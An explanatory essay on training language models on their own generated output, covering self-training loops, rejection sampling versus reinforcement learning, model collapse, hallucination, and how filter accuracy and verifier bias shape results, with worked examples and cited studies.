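# Training AI systems on their own generated data: which filters keep useful novelty and remove error

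## What does it mean to train a model on its own output?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given a stretch of text. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first fit the model's numerical parameters, called weights, to a very large body of text, mostly written by people. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In a second stage, called post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the model answers questions, writes working programs or follows instructions. People used to write most of the examples for this second stage, but the model itself now generates many of them.

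A self-training loop is a cycle in which a model generates outputs, a filter selects some of them, and developers train the model on the selection. The generator is the model when it produces candidate outputs. The filter is any rule, program, model or person that decides which outputs stay in the training set, and a verifier is a filter that judges whether an output is correct. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as generation, filtering and further training, and marks filtering as optional. But the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls the quality of the filter a critical bottleneck.

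### One turn of the loop

A developer gives the generator the same prompt four times: "A teacher buys 7 packs of 12 pens and hands out 59. How many are left?" The correct answer is 25. The four outputs differ because the generator draws its tokens at random.

| Output | Working | Answer | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 − 59 = 25 | 25 | keeps it |
| B | 7 × 12 = 74, then 74 − 59 = 25 | 25 | keeps it |
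| C | 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 − 59 = 35 | 35 | discards it |
| D | 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 + 59 = 143 | 143 | discards it |

The filter here compares the final answer with an answer key, so output B gets through because its two mistakes cancel out. Developers know that this can happen. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, the developers also favour questions on which the model's outputs agree, and they treat agreement as a sign of sound reasoning. But agreement could not distinguish B from A, because both give the same answer.

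Training then shifts the weights so that outputs like A and B become more probable. In the next round, the changed model works through the pens problem and thousands of others again. If all goes well, it reaches 25 more often and solves some problems it couldn't solve before. The faulty multiplication in B has also become slightly more probable.

This can work even when the generator is usually wrong. If it solves a problem on one attempt in ten, 16 attempts have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of producing at least one correct output. The filter then keeps the correct outputs as training examples. A problem that the model never solves contributes no correct examples, however many outputs the developer samples.

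### Two ways to train on the selection

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt and a target response, and adjusts the weights to make that response more probable. If π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to response y after prompt x, training minimises the average of −log π(y* | x) over the target responses y*. The formula does not depend on who wrote the target. When the targets are the best of the model's own outputs, practitioners call the procedure rejection sampling, a general idea that *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces to John von Neumann in 1951.

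Reinforcement learning works without a target response. The model produces outputs, a reward function assigns each one a number, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one widely known version, which subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0, the four outputs for the pens problem get 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B get a weight of +1 and C and D get a weight of −1. If all four outputs were right, or all four wrong, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem on that turn.

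*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the formulas for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which are closely related. In its basic form, reinforcement learning moves the weights along the average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x), where y is an output the model generates for prompt x, r is the reward, and ∇log π is the direction that makes y more probable. If r is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for the rest, the wrong outputs contribute nothing to the average, and the update becomes a supervised fine-tuning step on the correct outputs, A and B.

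Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in how they treat incorrect outputs. *SRFT* (2025) shows that, with rewards of +1 and −1, the reinforcement learning objective splits into a part that raises the probability of correct outputs, much as supervised fine-tuning does, and a part that lowers the probability of incorrect ones. Supervised fine-tuning omits the second part. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) says this improves stability, because an objective without negative examples has an upper bound, and it includes STaR, a 2022 method that filters by final answer, among the methods that work this way. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that the omission loses little, since fine-tuning on correct outputs approximates the full update. But its derivation assumes that right and wrong solutions differ only at a few steps, which fits a slip like the one in C better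 than a solution that starts from the wrong idea.

The two methods also differ in timing. Supervised fine-tuning usually works through a fixed batch, while reinforcement learning keeps drawing new outputs from the model as it changes. *SRFT* also notes that a model learning from its own outputs through reinforcement learning quickly becomes more deterministic. It then explores less and may lose breadth, the range of valid outputs it can produce.

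### Why developers do it

One motive for training on generated data is a shortage of human text. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, start from the premise that larger training runs now need far more of it than is available. They pretrained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that a standard rule of thumb recommends, and had generators produce new material from that text. The result was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the originals, though this multiplier may not hold for the largest current models, which are much bigger. Developers of larger models have still turned to synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model whose pretraining mix was prepared using more than 8 trillion tokens of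 synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them from rephrasing web pages.

The other shortage is of experts to write worked solutions, and the model's own output matters more here. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that dependence on human solutions limits scale, introduces human biases and keeps the model from surpassing its examples. The developers therefore began with reinforcement learning on a base model, scoring outputs with rules that checked final answers in mathematics and with test cases for code. The model produced 16 outputs for each question. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage used questions with known answers but no human-written solutions.

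Next, DeepSeek-AI used supervised fine-tuning on filtered output to make a more readable version of the model. The researchers drew several responses to each prompt from a model that had already gone through one stage of reinforcement learning, kept only the correct ones, and removed those that mixed languages or contained long, unreadable paragraphs. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and code. The full set of 804,745 examples also included about 200,000 on tasks such as writing and factual questions. These came partly from data used for an earlier model, so the often-quoted figure of 800,000 is higher than the number of examples the loop produced.

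A model trained on "its own output" is often trained on the output of a later version of the same base model. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, the developers collected about 1 million filtered examples from a model that had been through reinforcement learning. They used these examples to train the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, rather than the model that had generated them, and then started a second round of reinforcement learning from the result.

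### Whose output is it?

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek-AI did this when it used its large model's reasoning to train smaller ones. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a less obvious case. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote 5.4 million summaries of court decisions for pretraining, and another turned statements from encyclopedia articles into quiz questions. Adding these questions to a smaller NVIDIA model's training data raised its score on a multiple-choice test of facts from 40.24 to 50.16. The facts in the questions came from the articles and the phrasing came from Qwen3, so NVIDIA's model supplied neither.

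Training can combine distillation and self-training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also reports a stage in which the student model learns from text it writes itself, with token-by-token corrections from more than ten specialised teacher models.

Generated text also gets into training sets by accident. DeepSeek-AI pretrained its base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. No developer had checked those answers for correctness before they entered the training set. The base model may already have learned reasoning from other systems, so the claim that the model taught itself to reason needs qualification.

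These differences matter when someone cites a success with synthetic data as proof that models can improve themselves. A student can gain from a stronger teacher even with a poor filter, because the teacher's output contains information the student lacks. Nakamura and colleagues ask who would write the data to improve the strongest model. When a model trains on its own output, new information can enter only through the prompts and the filter. In the pens example, it enters through the answer key. Nakamura and colleagues found that capable models performed worse over successive rounds of training on their own freely generated text, an instance of what researchers call model collapse.

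### Why the generator produces plausible falsehoods

A hallucination is a fluent output that states something false or unsupported as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word only for plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

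Their explanation turns on a yes-or-no task: is this string a valid output? Divide all plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Build a test in which half the items are valid text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test, if one counts a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that kept nearly all its probability on valid strings, spread as it is in real text, would do very well. So where the valid strings cannot be told from the errors, the model must be giving some probability to errors, and it will sometimes write them. The bound is

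err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, err_IIV is its error rate on the yes-or-no test, and δ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, and a date that appears only once in the training text has very little effect on the model. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the text contains no errors. The argument applies to models that fit their training text well. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would fit the text very poorly.

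Post-training could in principle suppress the guessing, but Kalai and colleagues think that most benchmarks encourage it. They award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only raise the score. The answer key in the pens example has the same defect, because it would discard an honest "I am not sure" along with C and D. The next model's training data would then contain no examples of admitting uncertainty.

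### The difficulty of telling new truths from new errors

Suppose the prompt asks instead why a certain alloy cracks in the cold, and suppose nobody knows. The generator again gives four outputs, each with a different mechanism, none of them in any textbook. One may be right. All four came from the same process that produced the three wrong birthdays, drawing likely tokens one after another, and all four may be equally fluent. (A model could offer each of them openly as a hypothesis rather than as a fact, which changes what counts as an error.)

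When a model generates both true and false mechanisms, nothing in the text marks which are true. The model's probabilities reflect how well a statement fits the patterns in its training text, and a false mechanism can fit as well as a true one. The model's internal activations may contain some information about accuracy, since Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that they help predict whether its statements are accurate. A filter would still have to extract that information and be reliable on questions that nobody has answered yet.

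A filter that keeps only what existing sources support would have caught the birthdays, but it would also discard all four mechanisms, including the right one. Kalai and colleagues mention a wider definition of hallucination that has the same problem. It covers any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt, which can include true statements that are new. The wider definition does no harm for their purposes, because they assume that all the training text is true, and a falsehood cannot be grounded in true text.

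## What happens without a filter, and how accurate must a filter be?

Without a filter, everything the generator writes would enter the training set, including all four explanations for the cracked alloy and the false birthdays. No good ideas would be rejected, but they would still tend to disappear over several rounds, because each model trains on samples of its predecessor's writing, which contain few examples of what the predecessor rarely wrote. The resulting loss of accuracy and variety is called model collapse.

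### How rare cases disappear

A fact that appears in one of every 1,000 documents can disappear even if a generator has learned this frequency exactly. If the generator writes 1,000 documents, the chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained on those documents alone would then have no example of the fact, and neither would any model after it. If the fact survives, it may appear in one document or in three, and the next model learns the new frequency as if it were the true one. The frequency drifts like this from round to round, so the fact can still be lost later.

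*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each model copies the frequencies in its sample perfectly and never sees fresh data, chance eventually removes every output but one. Real models add further errors. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when one bell curve is fitted to data with two humps, and training may miss the best fit even when the network could represent it. Both errors can give probability to text that no person would write, and the next model learns from that text as if it were genuine. Errors therefore build up while rare but correct material disappears. The paper calls this loss of rare material early collapse, and uses late collapse for the stage when outputs bear little resemblance to the original data.

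They tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They cut Wikipedia text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on those predictions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When they kept no original text after the first round, they report a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at every round, the loss was minor. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

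More of the generated text became highly predictable to the original model, while a growing share was text that the original model would almost never have written. That matches the theory, but rare text probably disappeared faster in the experiment than it would in practice. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so passes over rare ones. The model was also tiny by current standards.

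### Adding generated data to the original data

Developers don't usually throw away their old text when they generate more. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. They pretrained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on held-out stories rose from round to round, and it rose faster when the models sampled more cautiously. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The size of the training set did not explain the difference, since a purely synthetic set that grew at the same rate still produced worse models, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so "original" data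 here doesn't mean human data.)

For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the difference has an exact form. Suppose each round supplies T examples with d features and noise of variance σ², and let c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the expected error of the first model. After n rounds the error is

replacing: c · n

accumulating: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c · π²/6

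When each round's data are added to the earlier data, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the set. Their noise therefore affects the estimate 1/i as much as it would if they were the whole set, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. After ten rounds, the squared error is 1.55 times that of the first model, compared with 10 times if each round's data replace the previous data. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times.

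Accumulation therefore limits the damage, but in this calculation no later model beats the one trained on the original data alone. The limit also may not hold outside linear regression. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces, the error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than without it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

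Fresh real data can do more than hold the line. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop in which every round adds some new real data and some generated data to everything collected before. Let α be the real share of each round's new data, and suppose that this kind of model, trained on n real examples, has an error that shrinks like n⁻ᵖ. After t rounds the error of the loop shrinks at least as fast as

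t^(−min(p, α)), apart from a logarithmic factor when p = α

Suppose p is 0.5. If more than half of the new data are real, the generated data do not slow the rate, and running four times as many rounds halves the guaranteed error. If only a tenth are real, the model still converges on the truth, but halving the guaranteed error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many rounds.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real text after the start, the variety of its word sequences fell almost to zero and its perplexity on held-out text steadily worsened. With 10% fresh real text in each round, the sequences stayed varied and perplexity kept improving. Most of the evidence for language models has to come from this experiment, because the theorem does not directly cover the loss that developers minimise when training them.

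If the real data are biased and nobody corrects the bias, the loop converges at the same rate, but to the biased data. If someone corrects the bias over time, the speed of correction becomes a third possible limit on the convergence rate, alongside p and α.

### Why experiments on unfiltered output disagree

The results so far concern whether a model can keep matching data it already has. Some researchers report that models improve when trained on their own text, while others report collapse. Nakamura and colleagues noticed that the two groups tend to run different experiments. Researchers who report improvement usually use capable models, carefully designed prompts and often a quality filter, and they score the results on tasks such as question answering. Those who report collapse usually let very small models write freely and score them by perplexity on the original text.

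To find out which of these differences matters, Nakamura and colleagues let two capable models, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, write freely, and measured both task performance and perplexity. In each round, a model wrote one billion tokens, starting from nothing or from a snippet of 3 or 64 tokens of real text, and then continued its pretraining on that text.

| Model | Average task score at the start | After three rounds |
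|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 | 58.4 to 59.0 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 | 63.1 to 63.6 |

Perplexity after three rounds was worse than at the start in every setting, though the losses were small. Training the 7B model on a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of its curriculum raised its average to 60.6, so the training procedure did not cause the losses, though the same text only kept the 13B model at its starting score. Low variety did not explain the losses either, since the researchers found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and later scores. When GPT-4o compared generated with original text, it rated the original better in most cases, and by a wider margin each round.

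Nakamura and colleagues also tried a simple filter. They had the 7B model generate three times as much text as they needed, then used the model's own probabilities to choose which third to keep. With the best version of this filter, the model scored 59.9 after one round, the same as the starting model, compared with 59.5 without the filter. They conclude that when self-training helps, the improvement comes from intelligence that people build into the pipeline.

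A result from Apple complicates that conclusion. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. They did not test the solutions and removed only empty answers and single-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's first-attempt success rate on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and the other five models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

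Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program that need different sampling. At "locks", only one token is right, but the model still gives a little probability to wrong ones. At "forks", several tokens are reasonable because each begins a different solution. A low sampling temperature reduces errors at locks but also reduces variety at forks, while a high temperature increases both. In their method, the model writes its training examples at a raised temperature, which evens out the choice among likely tokens, with a cut-off that excludes the least likely ones. Fine-tuning then builds this pattern into the weights. Changing only the original model's sampling settings moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%, so the settings alone could not produce the gain.

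Breadth appears to have grown as well. On hard problems, the share that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved within five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

The loop had no verifier to check whether the programs were correct, but it did have a cut-off that discarded the tokens the model found least probable. In a comparison of settings, the best run with a cut-off beat every run without one. This trimming resembles the first stage of model collapse, but it helps here because an improbable token at a lock is nearly always a bug. In an explanation of why an alloy cracks, the improbable word might be the new idea, and the cut-off would remove it. The result covers only a single round, and Zhang and colleagues read it as evidence that the models already had abilities that ordinary sampling failed to bring out.

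This result does not extend to every method called self-distillation. In some versions, a copy of the model that sees extra feedback acts as the teacher. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced one such method, SDPO, and found that it overfits its training problems, reduces the variety of solutions and does worse on new problems. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) puts a check back into Apple's recipe. The model writes several candidates for each problem and is fine-tuned only on those that pass verification.

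### How many of the kept items must be correct?

A verifier adds what the Apple method lacks, which is information about which outputs are right. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how reliable that information must be in a simple case. Every item has one of two labels, and the generator assigns the wrong label with probability p. The filter keeps a correctly labelled item with probability φ and an incorrectly labelled one with probability ψ. The researchers then train a linear classifier on what remains. With unlimited data, everything depends on whether p lies above or below

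p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Below p*, the new classifier agrees with the best possible one on every item, and above p* it gives the opposite answer on every item.

More than half of the items that pass the filter are correct exactly when p is below the threshold p*. This follows from rearranging the formula, because a share (1 − p)φ of the generator's outputs is correct and passes, and a share pψ is incorrect and passes. Without a filter, φ equals ψ and the threshold is 0.5. With a perfect filter, ψ is zero and the threshold is 1, so the generator only has to be right some of the time.

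Half matters here because there are only two labels, so every mistake on an item gives the same wrong answer. Longer answers can be wrong in many ways, and the mistakes need not reinforce each other. Feng and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). About 20% of its answers were within 1% of the truth. They then trained a new network on 10 million of these answers, 50 times the size of the original training set. Without a filter, the new network did worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy.

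They also built filters that let through a chosen fraction of wrong answers. The new network began to beat the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to letting through 54% of the wrong answers. With a generator that is right 20% of the time, only about one-third of the training set was then correct. So a filter can be worth having even when fewer than half of the items it keeps are right, at least if success means beating the generator rather than reaching perfection.

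The same paper gives a reason not to choose a filter by reputation. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on one eighth of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and three selectors chose which summaries to keep for training.

| Selector | What it kept | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| The professional summaries | Those with the most words in common with the professional version | Best of the three |
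| Llama-2, the generator itself | Those it found most probable | Better than the generator |
| Llama-3, a better summariser | Those it found most probable | About the same as random choice |

An eighth of the generated data, selected using the professional summaries, produced a better model than all of the original data. But this method requires a good answer to exist already. Surprisingly, Llama-3 was a worse selector than Llama-2. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy for it to learn from, while Llama-3's selections were less closely related to the quality of Llama-2's output. They add that Llama-2 was summarising articles outside its training set, so the articles supplied new information even when Llama-2 selected from its own output. Skill at the task was a poor guide to skill at selecting, so a developer would do better to measure φ and ψ on a sample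 of the generator's output.

### The same filter on rarer truths

Even good measurements of φ and ψ don't determine how clean the training set will be. The precision of a filter, the share of kept outputs that are correct, also depends on the base rate b, the share that was correct before filtering:

precision = bφ / (bφ + (1 − b)ψ)

Take a filter that keeps 90% of correct items and 20% of incorrect ones, and give it 10,000 outputs from each of two generators.

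| | 30% of outputs correct | 1% of outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 3,000 | 100 |
| Correct outputs kept | 2,700 | 90 |
| Incorrect outputs | 7,000 | 9,900 |
| Incorrect outputs kept | 1,400 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 66% | 4% |

The filter works equally well in both columns, but the right-hand one has so many wrong outputs that a fifth of them far outnumbers the 90 right ones. For this filter, p* is about 0.82, so in Feng and colleagues' two-label model the first generator, with an error rate of 0.70, would lead to a perfect classifier, and the second, at 0.99, would lead to one that is always wrong.

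In the right-hand column, for half of the kept items to be correct, the filter can pass only 90 of the 9,900 incorrect ones, or about 0.9%. For nine in ten to be correct, it can pass only 10, or about 0.1%. Keeping more of the correct items barely helps. If a filter kept all 100 of them but still passed 20% of the incorrect ones, less than 5% of the items it kept would be correct.

Several mediocre filters in a row could reach the target, but only if their mistakes are independent. Four filters that miss the same errors would do little better than one. Each independent filter multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect items by φ/ψ, which is 4.5 here. Starting from a ratio of 1 to 99, three such filters bring precision to about 48%, and four bring it to about 81% but discard a third of the correct items.

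Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much low precision reduces the benefit of training on generated programs. They built training sets of 1,300 programs written by a 4-billion-parameter model, controlled what fraction of them passed every test, and kept a fixed set of reference solutions in the mix. When all the generated programs were correct, the model solved 7.39 percentage points more of the held-out problems. The gain was 3.59 points when half were correct and 1.89 points when a quarter were.

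The gain was roughly proportional to precision, as though each correct program helped by a fixed amount and each wrong one only took up a place. It did not drop suddenly when precision fell to one half. If the pattern held at a precision of 4%, the gain would be about 0.3 points, but Zhou and colleagues tested nothing below 25%. Wrong programs can also do harm. In a related experiment, every added program was valid code that failed at least one test. First-attempt success did not change, but the share of problems solved within eight attempts fell by 3.16 points, so the model solved a narrower range of problems.

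Rejecting correct programs also did much less harm than accepting incorrect ones. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for every problem changed the result by only 0.03 points, while "admitting a quarter of false positives" lowered it by 1.58 points. For this kind of training, a developer should make the filter strict, provided that enough correct programs survive to fill the training set.

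### Repeated filtering moves a model towards its verifier

These calculations describe one round, but over many rounds a filter's consistent mistakes matter more than its random ones. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear regression in which the verifier has its own estimate of the answer. The verifier accepts generated data points that are close enough to its own prediction and rejects the rest. Training uses only the accepted points, never the verifier's estimate itself.

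Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 8. Suppose also that each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 8 | 9.5 | 10.25 | 10.63 | 10.81 |
| Distance from the truth | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

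The model improves quickly at first, then overshoots the true value and continues towards 11. A developer who stopped measuring after the second round would report steady progress.

Yi and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern in their setting. If θ̂ₖ is the model's estimate after k rounds and θ_c is the verifier's, the expected squared distance between them is at most

ρ²ᵏ · (the expected squared distance at the start) + sampling noise

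where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise vanishes if the amount of verified data grows from round to round. What remains is convergence to the verifier's estimate, wherever the truth may be. A verifier with no bias brings the model to the truth. One with a small bias produces early gains that level off or reverse, and one with a large bias makes the model worse than it was. A stricter verifier gets the model to the same place sooner.

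The early gains come from reducing random error, and the later losses come from bias. A model fitted to a small amount of real data has a lot of random error, which the filter reduces by discarding generated points far from the verifier's estimate. This also pulls the remaining data towards that estimate, which adds bias. In the first rounds the reduction in random error can outweigh the bias, but later there is little random error left to remove.

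Experiments with images fit this account. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. The verifier had been trained on 60,000 real images. The best retrained model scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Most of the improvement came early. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality plateaued earlier or declined, and without a verifier it degraded badly. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the verifier tending to reject digits that were harder to generate, so that filtering itself reduced variety.

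They also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with a small language model, selecting generated summaries by their similarity to professional ones. Scores rose and then levelled off. Without this filter, they stayed near the starting score rather than collapsing.

The theorem assumes a single correct set of parameters, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have nothing like it. Still, Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with biased data instead of a biased verifier. In both cases, the loop settles on the outside source of information used in every round.

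A perfect verifier would remove the bias, but a stricter verifier also accepts fewer answers. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study a verifier that knows the true answer and accepts any generated answer within a distance δ of it. The generator adds random noise of size σ̃ to its answers, which they compare to the sampling temperature of a language model. When this noise is large relative to the model's existing errors, and training updates all the parameters, the leading part of the inherited squared error is multiplied by (δ/σ̃)⁴. Halving δ then reduces that part about 16-fold and roughly halves the number of accepted answers. Over repeated rounds, a small enough δ shrinks the initial error geometrically.

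When the noise is small, the same strictness helps much less. The generator's answers are all close to what the model already predicts, so those that pass come mainly from questions the model already got right, and training on them teaches it little. Some noise therefore improves the result, but too much makes it worse. If training updates only some of the parameters, which is common because it takes less compute, a very strict threshold can increase the error because too few examples pass the filter. Compared with Yi and colleagues, Sheen and Zhou allow a more realistic variety of questions but assume that the verifier is never wrong.

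### What follows for rare new ideas

Correct new explanations are likely to be rare among a model's outputs, so a filter must reject almost all the wrong ones. If one conjecture in 1,000 is right, a filter that keeps 90% of the right ones must let through no more than about 0.09% of the wrong ones for at least half of its selection to be correct. Developers can make the generator produce more unusual ideas, which Sheen and Zhou's result would support, but most unusual ideas are wrong. The share of correct conjectures may then fall, and the filter would need to be even stricter.

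It's also hard to verify that a filter is that strict. To be 95% confident that it passes fewer than 0.9% of wrong items, a developer would have to test it on about 330 items known to be wrong and see it reject every one. For 0.09%, the developer would need about 3,300. These items would have to resemble the errors the generator really makes, because a filter that rejects absurd claims may still accept plausible ones. New conjectures can't serve as test items, because nobody knows yet which of them are wrong.

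Zhou and colleagues' advice to filter strictly also risks losing new ideas. Their filter could discard three quarters of the correct programs because other correct programs for the same problems remained. But a new idea may appear only once in a million outputs. If the filter rejects it, no duplicate remains, so the idea is missing from the next model's training data, like the fact that dropped out of the 1,000 documents.

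Better statistics would not help if the verifier's own estimate comes from current textbooks, because the loop in Yi and colleagues' model ends up at that estimate. Getting further would require a verdict from another source, such as a test on the alloy.

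## Which filters work when something outside the model can check the answer?

A test on the alloy would be an outside check, meaning one whose result doesn't depend on the generator's own judgment. Developers already use several such checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mentions running a program, submitting a proof to a proof checker, and observing how a game ends or an environment changes. People still write the reference answers, rules and environments behind these checks, but nobody has to read every output. Each check covers only part of what makes an output correct, and the errors it doesn't cover enter the training set.

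### Comparing final answers

The simplest check compares an output's final answer with a known one, as in the pens example. It has to recognise the same answer in different forms. *DeepSeek-R1* filtered mathematical outputs with SymPy, a symbolic algebra program that can determine that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. Some later questions had answers that no rule could compare, so *DeepSeek-R1* used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the output with the reference answer. The reference answer still provided the outside information, but the filter now also depended on how well DeepSeek-V3 made the comparison.

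The comparison can also reject correct answers. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) gave a score of zero to any response the verifier could not grade, which would include a correct answer in a format the verifier could not parse.

An early loop of this kind is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with questions that had known answers but no worked solutions. Each round went as follows:

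1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then writes a rationale (its reasoning in words) and an answer for every question.
2. The filter keeps each rationale that ends in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a rationale for it. The filter keeps the rationale if it does end in that answer.
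4. The researchers delete the hints, so that the model appears to have found these rationales unaided.
5. They fine-tune the original model on everything the filter kept, and the result writes the rationales for the next round.

Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, to avoid overfitting, and the loop stops when scores no longer rise. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR without the hint step reached 68.8%, although the filter kept rationales for only about 70% of the questions. On school mathematics problems, fine-tuning on answers alone scored 5.8%, and STaR without the hint step scored 10.1%.

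The method works only if the model already succeeds more often than chance. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

### Running tests

The usual check for code is to run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing shows only that the program is correct on those inputs. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and the tests use every number from 2 to 8. A program that accepts 2 and all odd numbers passes every test, and only a test with an odd non-prime, such as 9 or 15, would reveal the error.

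The filter's quality therefore depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek-AI collected 5,151 problems from the programming site Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder, neither of which publishes its full tests. The developers had DeepSeek-V2.5 write programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones to catch solutions that run too slowly. They then threw out any test that existing correct submissions failed. From the rest, they selected those that caught flaws in submissions known to be wrong.

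This procedure comes close to measuring φ and ψ, the shares of correct and incorrect items that a filter lets through. But the incorrect submissions came from the two sites, and a model in training may make mistakes that those submissions don't contain.

### The same checks at scale

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that used reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question. Rules and test cases graded the outputs, about 5.3 million in total. The run made 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The later rejection sampling stage supplied most of the 395,285 mathematics examples and 211,129 code examples in the fine-tuning set. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe.

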